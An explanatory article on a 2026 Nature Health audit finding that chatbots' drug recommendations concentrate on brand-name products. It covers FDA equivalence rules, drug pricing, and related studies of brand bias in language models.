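# AI chatbots and brand-name drugs: the 2026 study of drug recommendations and the evidence around it

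## Brand-name drugs, generics and how a chatbot comes to name one

On 26 October 2026, *Nature Health* published online a study of how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, recommend medicines. Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University in Japan and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas asked five models to recommend a product containing a given drug ingredient. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funded the work, said in its announcement, *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), that on average 97.5% of the first choices went to one product, usually a brand-name drug, although other products with the same ingredient existed.

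The researchers fixed the ingredient in advance, so the result is about which company's version of a drug a patient should take, not which drug. For most patients that choice makes little medical difference but can make a large difference to the bill, because of how medicines get their names, approvals and prices.

### One ingredient, several products

The active ingredient of a medicine is the substance that produces its effect. Nifedipine, for instance, relaxes blood vessels, and doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and for angina, the chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. Adalat CC and Procardia XL are two brand-name, long-acting nifedipine tablets. A brand-name drug is one that a company, usually the one that first developed it, sells under a proprietary name. Other companies make generics of both tablets. A generic has the same active ingredient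 as the brand, is approved as equivalent to it, and usually costs less.

A doctor could also treat the same patient's blood pressure with amlodipine, which is a therapeutic alternative to nifedipine because it treats the same condition with a different active ingredient. Switching between those two drugs is a medical decision, while replacing Procardia XL with its generic is mostly a matter of price.

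Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names?* describes the different processes that produce generic and brand names. Generic names go through a World Health Organization programme. They must contain a stem that shows the kind of drug (the "profen" in ibuprofen marks an anti-inflammatory painkiller) and may not contain promotional language. Consultants create brand names, aiming for five to nine letters and two to four syllables, and often prefer an invented word with no meaning. The Brand Institute, a naming firm, helps name three-quarters of the drugs approved in the United States each year. Scott Piergrossi, a president there, says commercials repeat a new name as often as possible because the public has to learn how to pronounce it. Prozac, a 1988 antidepressant, entered the Oxford English Dictionary.

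"Procardia XL" refers to one product, while "nifedipine" refers to the ingredient and also to several companies' products, because makers of generics mostly sell under the ingredient's name. A request for a named product therefore leans towards a brand, even without any preference for brands.

### When two products count as equivalent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and judges which of them are interchangeable. It publishes its judgments in a list known as the Orange Book, and the *Orange Book Preface* sets out the criteria for these judgments.

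A generic and its brand-name counterpart must first be pharmaceutical equivalents, with identical amounts of the same active ingredient, in the same dosage form, taken by the same route. They must also be bioequivalent, which means that when people take the same dose under similar conditions, there is no significant difference in how fast or how much of the ingredient reaches the site where it acts. The FDA's *What Makes a Generic the Same as a Brand-Name Drug?* explains that companies often show this by giving volunteers both products. The usual study measures the drug's peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time, then compares the averages for the two products. The entire 90% confidence interval for the ratio of those averages must lie between 80% and 125%, so a generic whose ratio is close to either limit will normally fail. The generic must also be adequately labelled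 and properly manufactured.

Products that pass should have "the same clinical effect and safety profile" when patients use them as labelled. They may still differ in shape, colour, flavour, preservatives, packaging and expiry date, and these differences occasionally matter. A patient may react to a colouring agent, or may need half a tablet when the substitute has no groove to break it along. The FDA accepts that a doctor may have good reason to insist on a particular product in such cases.

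Two products with the same active ingredient are not always equivalent. The FDA treats capsules of tetracycline hydrochloride and capsules of tetracycline phosphate complex as different products because the salts differ. An extended-release tablet, which releases the drug slowly, is not equivalent to an ordinary tablet of the same drug. The FDA also presumes that extended-release tablets from different manufacturers are not equivalent until a study shows otherwise, because manufacturers rarely use the same method to slow the release.

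The Orange Book records equivalence in letter codes. A code that begins with A means equivalent, and one that begins with B means that the evidence so far does not support equivalence. Some codes also carry a number, which separates products that contain the same drug in the same form but are not equivalent to each other. For example, Adalat CC and Procardia XL are both extended-release nifedipine tablets, but they are not bioequivalent. The FDA therefore gives Adalat CC and its generics the code AB1, and Procardia XL and its generics the code AB2. A patient on Procardia XL can switch to a generic that the FDA rates as equivalent if it is coded AB2, but not if it is coded AB1.

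Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that the ingredients in the 2026 study had an average of 5.5 FDA-approved products each. Unless a count of available products separates them by form and equivalence code, it will include some that are not true substitutes for one another.

### At the pharmacy

Virtually every US state has laws that encourage generic substitution, in which the pharmacist dispenses an equivalent generic when the doctor has prescribed the brand. States either allow substitution only for drugs on an approved list or allow it for all drugs except those on a prohibited list. The Orange Book contains advice for states on which drugs are equivalent, but it does not require anyone to dispense a particular drug.

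If a chatbot names Procardia XL and a doctor copies that onto a prescription, the pharmacist may well dispense a generic instead. The pharmacist can't do this if the doctor has marked the prescription to forbid substitution or if no equivalent generic exists. With medicines sold without a prescription, nobody intervenes when a customer who has read "Advil" in a chatbot's answer buys it instead of the cheaper ibuprofen on the same shelf.

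The cost of a brand-name drug differs for the pharmacy, the insurer and the patient. In an invented example, a manufacturer sets a list price of $300 for a month's supply. The pharmacy buys it from a wholesaler for $290, its acquisition cost. Some months later, the manufacturer pays the patient's insurer a $140 rebate in return for a favourable place on the insurer's list of covered drugs, which lowers the net price to about $160. The patient may have paid a flat $40, $75 under a plan that charges a quarter of the list price, or as much as the full $300 if they had not yet met the year's deductible.

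Generics seldom carry rebates that large, because their makers compete mainly on the price to the pharmacy. The price gap between a brand and its generic therefore tends to look wider in list prices and acquisition costs than in net prices. The study's cost estimate uses pharmacy acquisition cost, which excludes insurers' rebates.

### How a model arrives at a product name

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text by having it predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. After many repetitions, those numbers encode a great deal about which words tend to follow which. Further training on examples and graded answers then teaches the model to respond helpfully to questions. Nothing in this basic process resembles a pharmacist looking up a drug. A survey of British family doctors,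 *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, contrasts chatbots with traditional search engines, explaining that a chatbot generates its answer from "probabilistic patterns learned during training".

When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A drug name such as Procardia usually takes several rounds to produce.

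Suppose that a user asks for a nifedipine product for high blood pressure, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the model can produce each product name in a single step. Training has left it with a probability of 70% for Procardia XL and 30% for Adalat CC. (These figures are made up.) One might expect the answers to split 70 to 30 over many repetitions, but that depends on a setting called temperature, usually written T. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

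| Temperature | Procardia XL | Adalat CC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

At low temperatures, the software strongly favours the most probable continuation, so a name with a moderate lead over its rivals appears in nearly every answer. Near-unanimous answers therefore do not require near-unanimous training text. It would be enough for one name to be somewhat more common than its rivals in the relevant contexts. Later training can have a similar effect if it rewards one confident answer over a spread of them.

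Price can influence this calculation only through words. If the user asks for the cheapest option, the word "cheapest" changes the probabilities, because many passages in the training text connect low cost with generics. If the user doesn't mention cost, the model may still bring it up, but no step in the process requires it to. The same is true of the FDA's equivalence codes and the patient's insurance coverage.

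Many chatbots can now search the web. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. This makes the model much more likely to use names that appear in those passages. The answer can include a generic that reached the market after training ended, or a price from last week. It also depends on which pages the search engine ranks first, so a product that dominates the search results can enter the answer through them as well as through the training data.

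When a chatbot uses a drug database, the software looks up the ingredient in a structured table, such as the Orange Book or a price list, and adds the matching rows to the model's input. A complete table includes every approved product, even those that hardly anyone writes about. The model still determines which product to list first unless the developers set a rule, such as sorting by price. A database can therefore give the model information it lacked about cheaper products without changing how it orders them.

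Some medical chatbots draw on a restricted set of sources. OpenEvidence, a free service for US clinicians, licenses content from leading journals to generate its answers, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Medical journals mostly refer to drugs by their generic names, so retrieving from them should make a chatbot more likely to name the ingredient than the brand. The *Nature Health* study tested five general or medical language models, and its results do not necessarily apply to a service of this kind.

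### How many people ask

Survey estimates of how many Americans take health questions to AI range from a quarter of adults to well over half. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons and 22% use them to get information about treatments. A Harris Poll found that more than three in five Americans use AI tools for medical information, with 26% asking about side effects or dosage, according to Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026).

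Some higher figures on side effects come from narrower groups. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 46% of people who had asked AI about health in the previous 30 days had used it to understand medication side effects. Only a quarter of all adults had ever asked AI about health. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 54% of patients research side effects with AI, but the company sells clinical software, which is a reason to rely on the Pew and Gallup numbers instead.

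Asking about a side effect is also different from asking which product to buy. None of Pew's eight reasons is about choosing between products, and someone who asks whether nifedipine causes swollen ankles usually has the tablets already. These figures show how many people might see a brand name in a chatbot's answer, and presumably far fewer act on one.

Doctors are more directly involved in choosing a drug, and some use AI at work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew on 1,692 US physicians. Among those who answered the question, 39% used AI at work for summaries of research and standards of care. In the same survey, 68% of doctors would sometimes or definitely want patients to ask AI about medications and side effects.

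A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026 gives a more direct view of what clinicians ask. It analysed 271 million questions that more than 950,000 US clinicians put to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language medical site, reports that 33.1% of the doctors' questions were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to it. The study did not measure whether the answers were right. According to the article, most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so the tools' reliability in choosing a treatment or a dose is largely unknown.

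## The audit with simulated patients

*Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations* is a study by Junya Sato of MD Anderson (first author), Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University (senior author) and their colleagues. This account relies on the funder's announcement and press reports. The researchers audited each model by asking it much the same question many thousands of times, changing the patient's details, and counting which products it recommended. The simulated patients were written cases about fictional people.

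### How the researchers set it up

According to Wanjek, the study used more than 177,000 simulated patients. Each case stated one of 123 pairings of a disease and an active ingredient, and the researchers varied the patients' demographic and socioeconomic characteristics. If nifedipine for high blood pressure and nifedipine for angina count as separate pairings, there were fewer than 123 different ingredients.

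The audit tested five models. GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Flash (Google) and Llama 4 (Meta) are general-purpose models, and MedGemma is a Google model adapted for medicine. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, reports that the researchers asked each model for three FDA-approved products. The product a model listed first was its first-choice recommendation, and the study's best-known figure, 97.5%, covers only those first choices.

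A Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Чат-боты рекомендуют самые дорогие бренды лекарств вместо дешевых аналогов* (2026), counts about 883,000 responses in total. That fits one answer from each of five models about each of 177,000 patients, which would make 885,000. If the researchers divided the patients evenly, each pairing had about 1,440 patients.

The sample is very large only in its number of simulated patients. With 1,440 versions of a patient who takes nifedipine, the researchers could measure precisely how much a patient's age or circumstances change the answer about nifedipine. They could not learn anything from those answers about a drug that is not on the list. For judging how models treat medicines in general, the sample is 123 pairings and five models, and the choice of ingredients matters more than the number of patients.

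### What the 97.5% measures

Product concentration is the share of first-choice recommendations that goes to the most-named product. If a model answers questions about 1,440 patients who take nifedipine and puts Procardia XL first for 1,404 of them, its product concentration for nifedipine is 1,404 ÷ 1,440, or 97.5%. The study's figure is an average across pairings of a model and a drug, so some pairings will have come out higher and others lower.

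The ingredients had an average of 5.5 approved products each, so if the models had spread their first choices evenly, each product would have received about 18% of them (100 ÷ 5.5). That benchmark is a little too low, because ingredients with few products raise the average share. For example, if half the ingredients had two products and half had nine, the mean would still be 5.5, but the even shares would be 50% and 11%, which average 31%. The observed figure is far above both 18% and 31%.

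High concentration means that the models were consistent and that most of the available products almost never came first. Whether that is a problem depends on which product they kept choosing. A pharmacist who always named the cheapest equivalent product, for example, would have a concentration of 100%. An even spread would not be a sign of good advice, since picking products at random would come close to it.

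The average concentration of 97.5% also means that the models mostly gave the same first choice whatever the patient's circumstances. Suppose a third of the patients in a pairing were poor, and the model put a cheap generic first for them and a brand first for everyone else. Concentration for that pairing would be 67%. For the average to stay at 97.5%, this could have happened in at most about nine of the 123 pairings, even if every other pairing was at 100%.

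The five models had an average concentration of 97.5%, so none can have been below 87.5%, even if the other four were at 100%. That includes MedGemma, so its medical training did not lead it to spread its first choices widely.

According to Wanjek, the models largely favoured the same products. Wanjek warns that agreement among several AI systems does not make their advice impartial. That seems right, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, so five matching answers are much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

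### How strong the preference for brands was

A model's recommendations can concentrate on a brand or on a generic, so product concentration differs from the share of answers that name a brand. The table shows three invented sets of first choices for 100 patients who take nifedipine.

| First choices | Product concentration | Share naming a brand |
|---|---|---|
| Procardia XL 97, Adalat CC 3 | 97% | 100% |
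| One company's generic 97, Procardia XL 3 | 97% | 3% |
| Procardia XL 50, Adalat CC 50 | 50% | 100% |

24 Канал treats the two as one, reporting that the models put one commercial brand first in 97.5% of cases. Other accounts describe the preference for brands less precisely. JST says the models tend to favour brand-name drugs over generics. Wanjek quotes Ueda as saying that the recommendations were "mostly for brand-name drugs". The Italian news agency AGI, in a story carried by Zazoom's *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026), says the models "often" favour brands.

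All the accounts clearly show a preference for brands, but these words don't establish how large it was. Nearly every patient within a pairing got the same first choice, so the brand share is roughly the fraction of pairings in which the favourite was a brand. "Mostly" would be true if that happened in 65 of the 123 pairings (53%) or in 120 of them (98%).

Some summaries are also unclear about the cheaper options, which had the same active ingredient as the products that the models recommended. 24 Канал first calls them affordable alternatives with a similar action, although its article later correctly describes them as identical in composition. "Similar action" would fit amlodipine, a therapeutic alternative to nifedipine, so a reader could conclude that the models had overlooked cheaper drugs of a different kind, something the researchers didn't test.

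For the same reason, pressetext's headline, *KI-Sprachmodelle versagen bei Medikamenten* ("AI language models fail at medicines"), is too strong. A patient who took the recommended product would normally have received the intended ingredient, probably at a higher price.

### Older products and discontinued ones

The favoured products tended to be prominent on Google and to have their own Wikipedia pages. Pace adds that the models tended to neglect recently approved products and those that doctors prescribe most often.

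Both kinds of neglect may largely result from the preference for brands. Among products with the same ingredient, the brand is usually the oldest, because makers of generics must wait until its patents and other legal protections expire or a court sets them aside. Once generics are on sale, they usually account for most of the drug's prescriptions. A model that only favoured brands would therefore also seem to neglect newer products and commonly prescribed ones. To show that a product's age matters separately, researchers would have to compare old and new generics of the same drug, or old and new brands.

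Pace also reports that some recommendations were for products no longer on the market. Whatever one thinks of brands, this is an error, because the patient cannot buy the product. It is unsurprising, since web pages about a medicine stay online after the company stops selling it, and a model trained on them cannot automatically detect that they are out of date. The request for three products may have made such errors more common, because a model with two good answers still had to give a third. An obsolete name in third place would also matter less than one in first place.

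A doctor who copied a discontinued name onto a prescription would probably get a call from the pharmacist, who could suggest a version still on sale. The mistake would probably only cause a delay. A patient looking for a non-prescription product would have to find an available version alone.

### Agreement with real prescribing

24 Канал reports that the models' recommendations matched doctors' actual prescriptions in 29.7% of responses. Only that outlet gives the figure, though Wanjek also reports that the models' choices often differed from real-world prescribing patterns.

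If a match means that the model's first choice was the most prescribed product, 29.7% is about 37 of the 123 pairings. Picking a product at random would match about 18% of the time, or somewhat more if the number of products varies a lot between ingredients. On this reading, the models did only modestly better than chance at naming the most prescribed product.

Because the ingredient was fixed, a model could score zero on this measure and still recommend the drug a doctor would have chosen for every patient. The result therefore doesn't show that the models disagreed with doctors about treatment 70% of the time.

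The type of prescription data also matters. Many US datasets record what the pharmacy dispensed, which can differ from what the doctor prescribed. If a doctor prescribes Procardia XL and the pharmacist substitutes a generic, dispensing data would show a model that recommended Procardia XL as disagreeing with real practice, even though it matched the prescription. Part of the gap between the model and real practice would then come from generic substitution rather than doctors' prescribing habits.

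### Whether the question invited brand names

Asking for a named product makes a brand-name answer more likely, and the audit's design probably strengthened this effect. The researchers supplied the ingredient, so a model that answered "nifedipine" would only have repeated part of the question. To recommend a specific generic product, it would also have to name the manufacturer, and people seldom write about generics that way.

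Some of the preference for brands may therefore come from how the question was asked. Many pharmacists, if asked to name three nifedipine products, would presumably also start with Procardia XL, without meaning that anyone should pay extra for it. The comparison with prescribing has the same weakness, because the chatbots were asked to name products, while prescribers decide what patients take.

This objection has limits. The researchers wanted recommendations for a patient, not just a list of names. People ask chatbots which product to buy, and a brand at the top of the answer can influence them whatever the reason it appears there. The models also kept mostly recommending a limited set of products when the researchers told them to prioritise cheaper or generic ones, so the wording of the original question can't be the whole explanation.

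Ignorance of generics is not a likely explanation either. Euronews (2025) describes an earlier experiment on three of OpenAI's ChatGPT models and two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers confirmed that the models could match brand-name drugs to their generic equivalents, then asked them deliberately illogical questions. Danielle Bitterman of the US health system Mass General Brigham, one of the researchers, concluded that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness ahead of critical thinking. A similar tendency could have led the models in the audit to name a product because they were asked for one, even if it would have been more useful to say that any equivalent generic will do.

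To test whether models favor brands because their names are easier to recall, researchers could show a model every approved product for an ingredient, in random order and with the manufacturers' names, and ask it to choose. If it still picked the brand, ease of recall could not be the cause. If its choices spread out or moved to generics, the original result would have depended heavily on which names the model recalled most easily.

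Looking only at first choices also leaves out part of what a user would see. Three products are more than half of the 5.5 available on average. If a model always put Procardia XL first and a generic second, its product concentration would be 100%, but a user would still learn that a generic exists. In a conversation, the order may matter less than whether the cheaper product appears at all.

### Whether the models could search the web

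Neither JST nor the press accounts mention web search, but the models probably didn't use it. The study had 177,000 cases, so the researchers almost certainly sent them by program, and models used that way generally don't search the web unless the programmer turns the feature on. Llama 4 and MedGemma, which anyone can download, have no search engine built in.

If search was off, the audit measured what the models had learned in training. The discontinued products and the neglect of recent approvals would be consistent with this, since a model without search cannot check what is on sale today. The audit's percentages might then not apply to chatbots that search.

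### From fictional patients to real users

With simulated patients, researchers can give every model identical cases and change one patient characteristic while keeping everything else the same, which they could not do with real conversations. They can also collect bad advice without anyone following it.

A written case is limited because it does not behave like a person. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of people using models for medical decisions, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre calls it the largest user study of its kind in *Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The centre reports that models now excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge but pose risks to people seeking help with their own symptoms, because they tend to give inaccurate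 and inconsistent information.

That study was about symptoms and decisions on care, so it has no direct bearing on brands, but it shows that a model's performance on neatly prepared test cases can be a poor guide to what happens when people use it. The Osaka cases were neatly prepared in that each one already included the ingredient. Someone with a headache is more likely to ask what to take for it. The model then has to choose an ingredient before it can choose a product, and may well answer "ibuprofen" and stop there. Real users can also mention that they have no insurance, or reply to a brand name by asking whether there is a cheaper version. These differences would probably make real answers less concentrated than 97.5%, although other features of real conversations could have the opposite effect. For example, a user who asks about "Advil" by name has introduced the brand before the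 model answers.

The audit measured a tendency in the models. It did not measure how much that tendency changes what people buy, because no patient, doctor or pharmacist acted on any of the 883,000 responses.

### Newer models and other countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in the study, so the exact percentages apply only to the versions tested. Still, models from four companies behaved alike, which makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one version. Newer models may well share the tendency if their developers have done nothing about it, though only a repeat of the audit would show whether they do.

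For *¿Qué tal se le da a la IA recomendar fármacos?* (2026), Redacción Médica asked the economist Beatriz González López-Valcárcel to help interpret the study and judge whether it would apply in Spain. According to the headline, AI lacks clinical street experience and relies too much on digital fame. The models' low agreement with prescribing gives some support to the claim about experience, but only for the choice of product. The ingredient was already fixed, so the study didn't test the models' judgment about which drug a patient needed.

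Because the researchers asked for FDA-approved products, the models' answers concerned the American market. The same ingredient can have different brand names, prices and substitution rules in Spain. Models are also trained on far less text in Spanish than in English, so a Spanish version of the audit might find that they favour particular brands less strongly, or that they recommend American brand names that no Spanish pharmacy sells.

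## The link with online visibility

The products the five models favoured tended to be easy to find online. Pace reports a correlation between the drugs the chatbots suggested and those that appear at the top of Google's results or have a Wikipedia entry. Wanjek quotes a statement by Ueda that the models mostly recommended drugs "highly visible in Google searches" and "treatments with dedicated Wikipedia pages".

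Some coverage went further and blamed marketing. Wanjek writes that "company promotion" appears to sway AI, and 24 Канал describes the favoured drugs as widely advertised. Promotion may well be part of the explanation, but this correlation can't establish that.

### Why visibility does not measure promotion

Google labels paid advertisements and ranks its ordinary results by its own estimates of how relevant and trustworthy each page is. Volunteers write Wikipedia under rules that forbid promotion and require that independent sources have covered a subject. A high ranking or a Wikipedia page does not show how much a company spent on advertising.

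A drug can stay prominent online long after its promotion ends. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and there is still a lot about it online, much of it about the lawsuits. A company can also promote a drug heavily without making it prominent online, for example by sending sales representatives to doctors' offices.

The meaning of the Wikipedia indicator also depends on which entries the researchers counted. Wikipedia normally titles an article about a medicine with the name of its active ingredient, and brand names usually redirect there. A few brands, such as Tylenol, also have separate articles. If the researchers counted only those articles, the indicator identifies unusually famous products. If they also counted brand names that redirect, it mostly records whether a product has a name of its own, which every brand does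 and most generics don't.

Brands also tend to be more visible than generics, so researchers would have to compare brands with each other to isolate the effect of visibility, as they would for a product's age. For example, if the models consistently put the more visible of Procardia XL and Adalat CC first, visibility would predict their order, which brand status can't do because both are brands.

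### Why a model might favour brands

Marketing is the most obvious possible cause of the models' preference for brand names. When a company launches a drug, it pays for commercials, websites and press releases. Journalists write about the drug, and patients discuss it online under its brand name. Models train mainly on text, so a television commercial affects them mostly by leading people to write about the drug. If marketing is the cause, the models should recommend the brands with the largest advertising budgets more often than other brands of similar age. The preference should also be weaker for hospital drugs, which companies rarely advertise to the public.

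Advertising can influence a model more directly if it appears in the model's input. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that a labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The simulated patient prompts in the Osaka audit presumably contained no advertisements, so marketing could have affected those answers only through what the models had learned in training.

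Another possible explanation is that people have been writing about the brand for longer. Until generics arrive, every news story, safety warning and patient's account about the ingredient concerns that one product. If this explanation is right, the models should keep favouring old brands after their makers stop promoting them, and should neglect recent approvals. The neglect of recent approvals and the discontinued products in the audit both fit this explanation better than current marketing, because companies concentrate their promotion on newer drugs and usually cut it once generics arrive. Past marketing is harder to rule out, since it added to the same old text.

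A third explanation is that brand names distinguish products better than generic names do. Karet (2019) reports in *How Do Drugs Get Named?* that a US naming programme has assigned a generic name to every active ingredient since the 1960s. Makers of generics mostly share that name, so web pages about nifedipine do not make any particular generic stand out. A brand name belongs to one product and can also hint at what it does. Global Health NOW gives the example of Fabhalta, the brand name of iptacopan, which treats a rare blood disorder. "Fab" evokes both "fabulous" and factor B, the protein that the drug inhibits, and "halta" suggests stopping it.

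If the preference depends on names, models should recommend even a little-known brand with no advertising over a generic. They should also favor the original brand less when generics have distinctive names. American birth-control pills could test this, because makers usually give generic versions their own names, such as Sprintec. A model could recommend Sprintec as easily as the older brand it copies.

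The last explanation is that developers train models to give one confident answer. This would account for product concentration better than for the preference for brands. It predicts that a model's answers will be more varied before that stage of training, and that afterwards whichever product was already ahead will take nearly all the first choices, whether or not it is a brand.

More than one of these explanations could be right. Marketing and a long history might give Procardia XL a modest lead that later training amplifies.

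### Experiments on drug names

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how models react to drug names by swapping brand and generic names in medical exam questions and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The questions came from MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections that developers use to compare models, and physicians helped match the names. On the resulting dataset, called RABBITS, the models' scores consistently fell by 1% to 10%.

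The swap wouldn't lower the score of a doctor who knows that Advil is ibuprofen. Gallifant and colleagues suspected that some of the test questions had been in the models' training text. If so, the models could have partly memorised the answers, and an unfamiliar name would make those answers harder to reproduce. On this reading, the experiment shows that the exact wording of the training text matters, which gives general support to the familiarity explanation but doesn't show that models favour brands.

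A companion experiment from the same year, on cancer drugs, came closer to testing for a preference. It compared three OpenAI models, all now several generations old, on tasks that used either the brand or the generic name. The models were good at matching brand and generic names, with GPT-4o's accuracy at 97.4% for brands and 94.7% for generics. But in a word-association test, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favor brands. Its odds of associating a name with effectiveness were 1.43 times as high for brands as for generics, and its odds of associating a name with freedom from side effects were 1.76 times as high.

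Other results from the same experiment make it hard to call this a general preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average sentiment score was higher for generic names (0.95) than for brand names (0.67). In a task about harmful drug interactions, all three models had an accuracy below 26%, and the kind of name used made no significant difference.

Later experiments built on models' ability to match names, including the 2025 one in which researchers put illogical questions to models. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how much a model has learned about an individual drug and how much it infers from the ending of the drug's name. They combined invented beginnings with real endings to make names such as "dimicillin", which looks like an antibiotic because of "-cillin", and asked ten models about these drugs. The models were much more likely to treat these names as real medicines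 than complete nonsense names such as "dimiglimto".

The researchers then tested three smaller models on 653 real drugs. They compared each model's answers for the real name, the real ending with an invented beginning, the real beginning with an invented ending, and a wholly invented name. In a made-up example, a model might give the correct definition of ampicillin a probability of 90% for the real name, 70% when only the ending is real, 20% when only the beginning is real, and 10% for a wholly invented name. The real name therefore raises the probability by 80 percentage points over an invented one. The ending alone accounts for 60 of those points, or three-quarters, and the beginning alone for 10. The remaining 10 come from recognising the complete name.

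On the multiple-choice version of the task, OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, relied mainly on the name's ending for 120 of the drugs and on the complete name for 115. For another 384, its answers did not reliably differ from those it gave for invented names. OLMo relied more on the complete name when a drug appeared more often in its training text, and in this task it also relied less on the ending. The association between frequency and recognition of the complete name was weak, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.19 in the two tasks, equivalent to about 3% to 4% of the variation in the drugs' rankings.

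The experiment used ingredient names, so it compared one drug with another rather than brands with generics. It does support an assumption that the familiarity explanation depends on, that a model learns more about a name when people have written more about it. The weak correlation suggests that a simple count of mentions would poorly predict what a model has learned about a drug.

### Brands of ordinary products

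Skincare creams of the same type, like equivalent medicines, often contain nearly identical active ingredients. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with the 10% expected if they had chosen at random.

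This preference was easy to overcome when the invented brand had better specifications. In a head-to-head comparison, the invented brand won 64% to 80% of the time with the smallest advantages that Chu and Hou tested. They estimate that it would win half the time with a rating just 0.075 stars higher, or a price 7.3% lower. However, the results varied widely between models. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time on a GPT model but only 22% on Claude.

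Across all these trials, the brand accounted for 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while price, rating and reviews accounted for 82.4%. These percentages depend on the products in the experiment, and the brand's share would have been larger if Chu and Hou had used smaller differences in quality. The name worked as a tiebreaker, which is a more useful finding than the percentages.

Equivalent medicines are by definition close to identical except in price. Most generics are cheaper by far more than 7.3%, so if models chose drugs the way they choose skin cream, a model that was shown the prices would often choose the generic. A model that answers from memory isn't shown prices, so a familiar name could matter much more than it does in an experiment that displays every product's price.

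Chu and Hou also tested marketing language by adding it to an invented brand's description without changing the specifications. Claims that resembled scientific evidence, including made-up clinical trials, let the invented brand win 73.3% of the time. Warnings that stock was running out worked only 11.6% of the time. This matters for medicines because much of their promotion takes the form of evidence. A company can publicise a real trial of its brand, but a maker of generics seldom has a comparable one.

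*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) treats two kinds of brand bias separately. It defines popularity bias as a systematic preference for brands with a large market share, and tests for familiarity bias by swapping real and invented brand names on product pages. It also notes that a preference for a well-known brand may reflect a better product, or what most customers expect. The argument about quality is much weaker for medicines that the FDA rates as equivalent.

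The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) found that models such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to rely on "narrow, repetitive sets of familiar brands" when asked for the best product. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) uses mean reciprocal rank, a measure that gives partial credit to products ranked below first. A product scores 1 for coming first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The measure averages these scores over many answers, so a generic that always came second would score 0.5.

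But models do not always recommend the most famous brand. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models about 42 brand categories, from soft drinks to airlines. The models usually named Nike when asked for a running-shoe brand but chose Brooks when asked to recommend one. The table shows how their answers changed as the question called for more judgement.

| What Parikh asked for | Categories in which the models' most common brand changed | Answers matching the brand the same model usually named |
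|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

The models named market leaders, but most of the brands they picked were smaller ones with a specialist following. If drug recommendations worked this way, asking for recommendations in the audit should have moved the models away from the best-known products. The results may differ because Nike has rivals with distinctive names and enthusiastic customers, whereas most of Procardia XL's rivals are generics that nobody writes about individually. That would favour the explanation based on names, though a comparison between shoes and blood-pressure tablets is only weak evidence for it.

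Parikh also looked at when this behaviour forms in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers mostly left the models' picks unchanged. The picks changed during direct preference optimisation, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to make the better one more probable. At this stage, the probability of picking the specialist brand over the market leader rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models.

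The pairs of answers contained almost no relevant brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs for one of the models and found only three in which the better answer recommended the brand that the models later favoured, and one in which the worse answer did. Preference optimisation also changed choices unrelated to brands. When one model was asked to choose a sauce, its probability of answering "pesto" was 5% before any of this later training, 27% after training on the example answers and 67% after preference optimisation.

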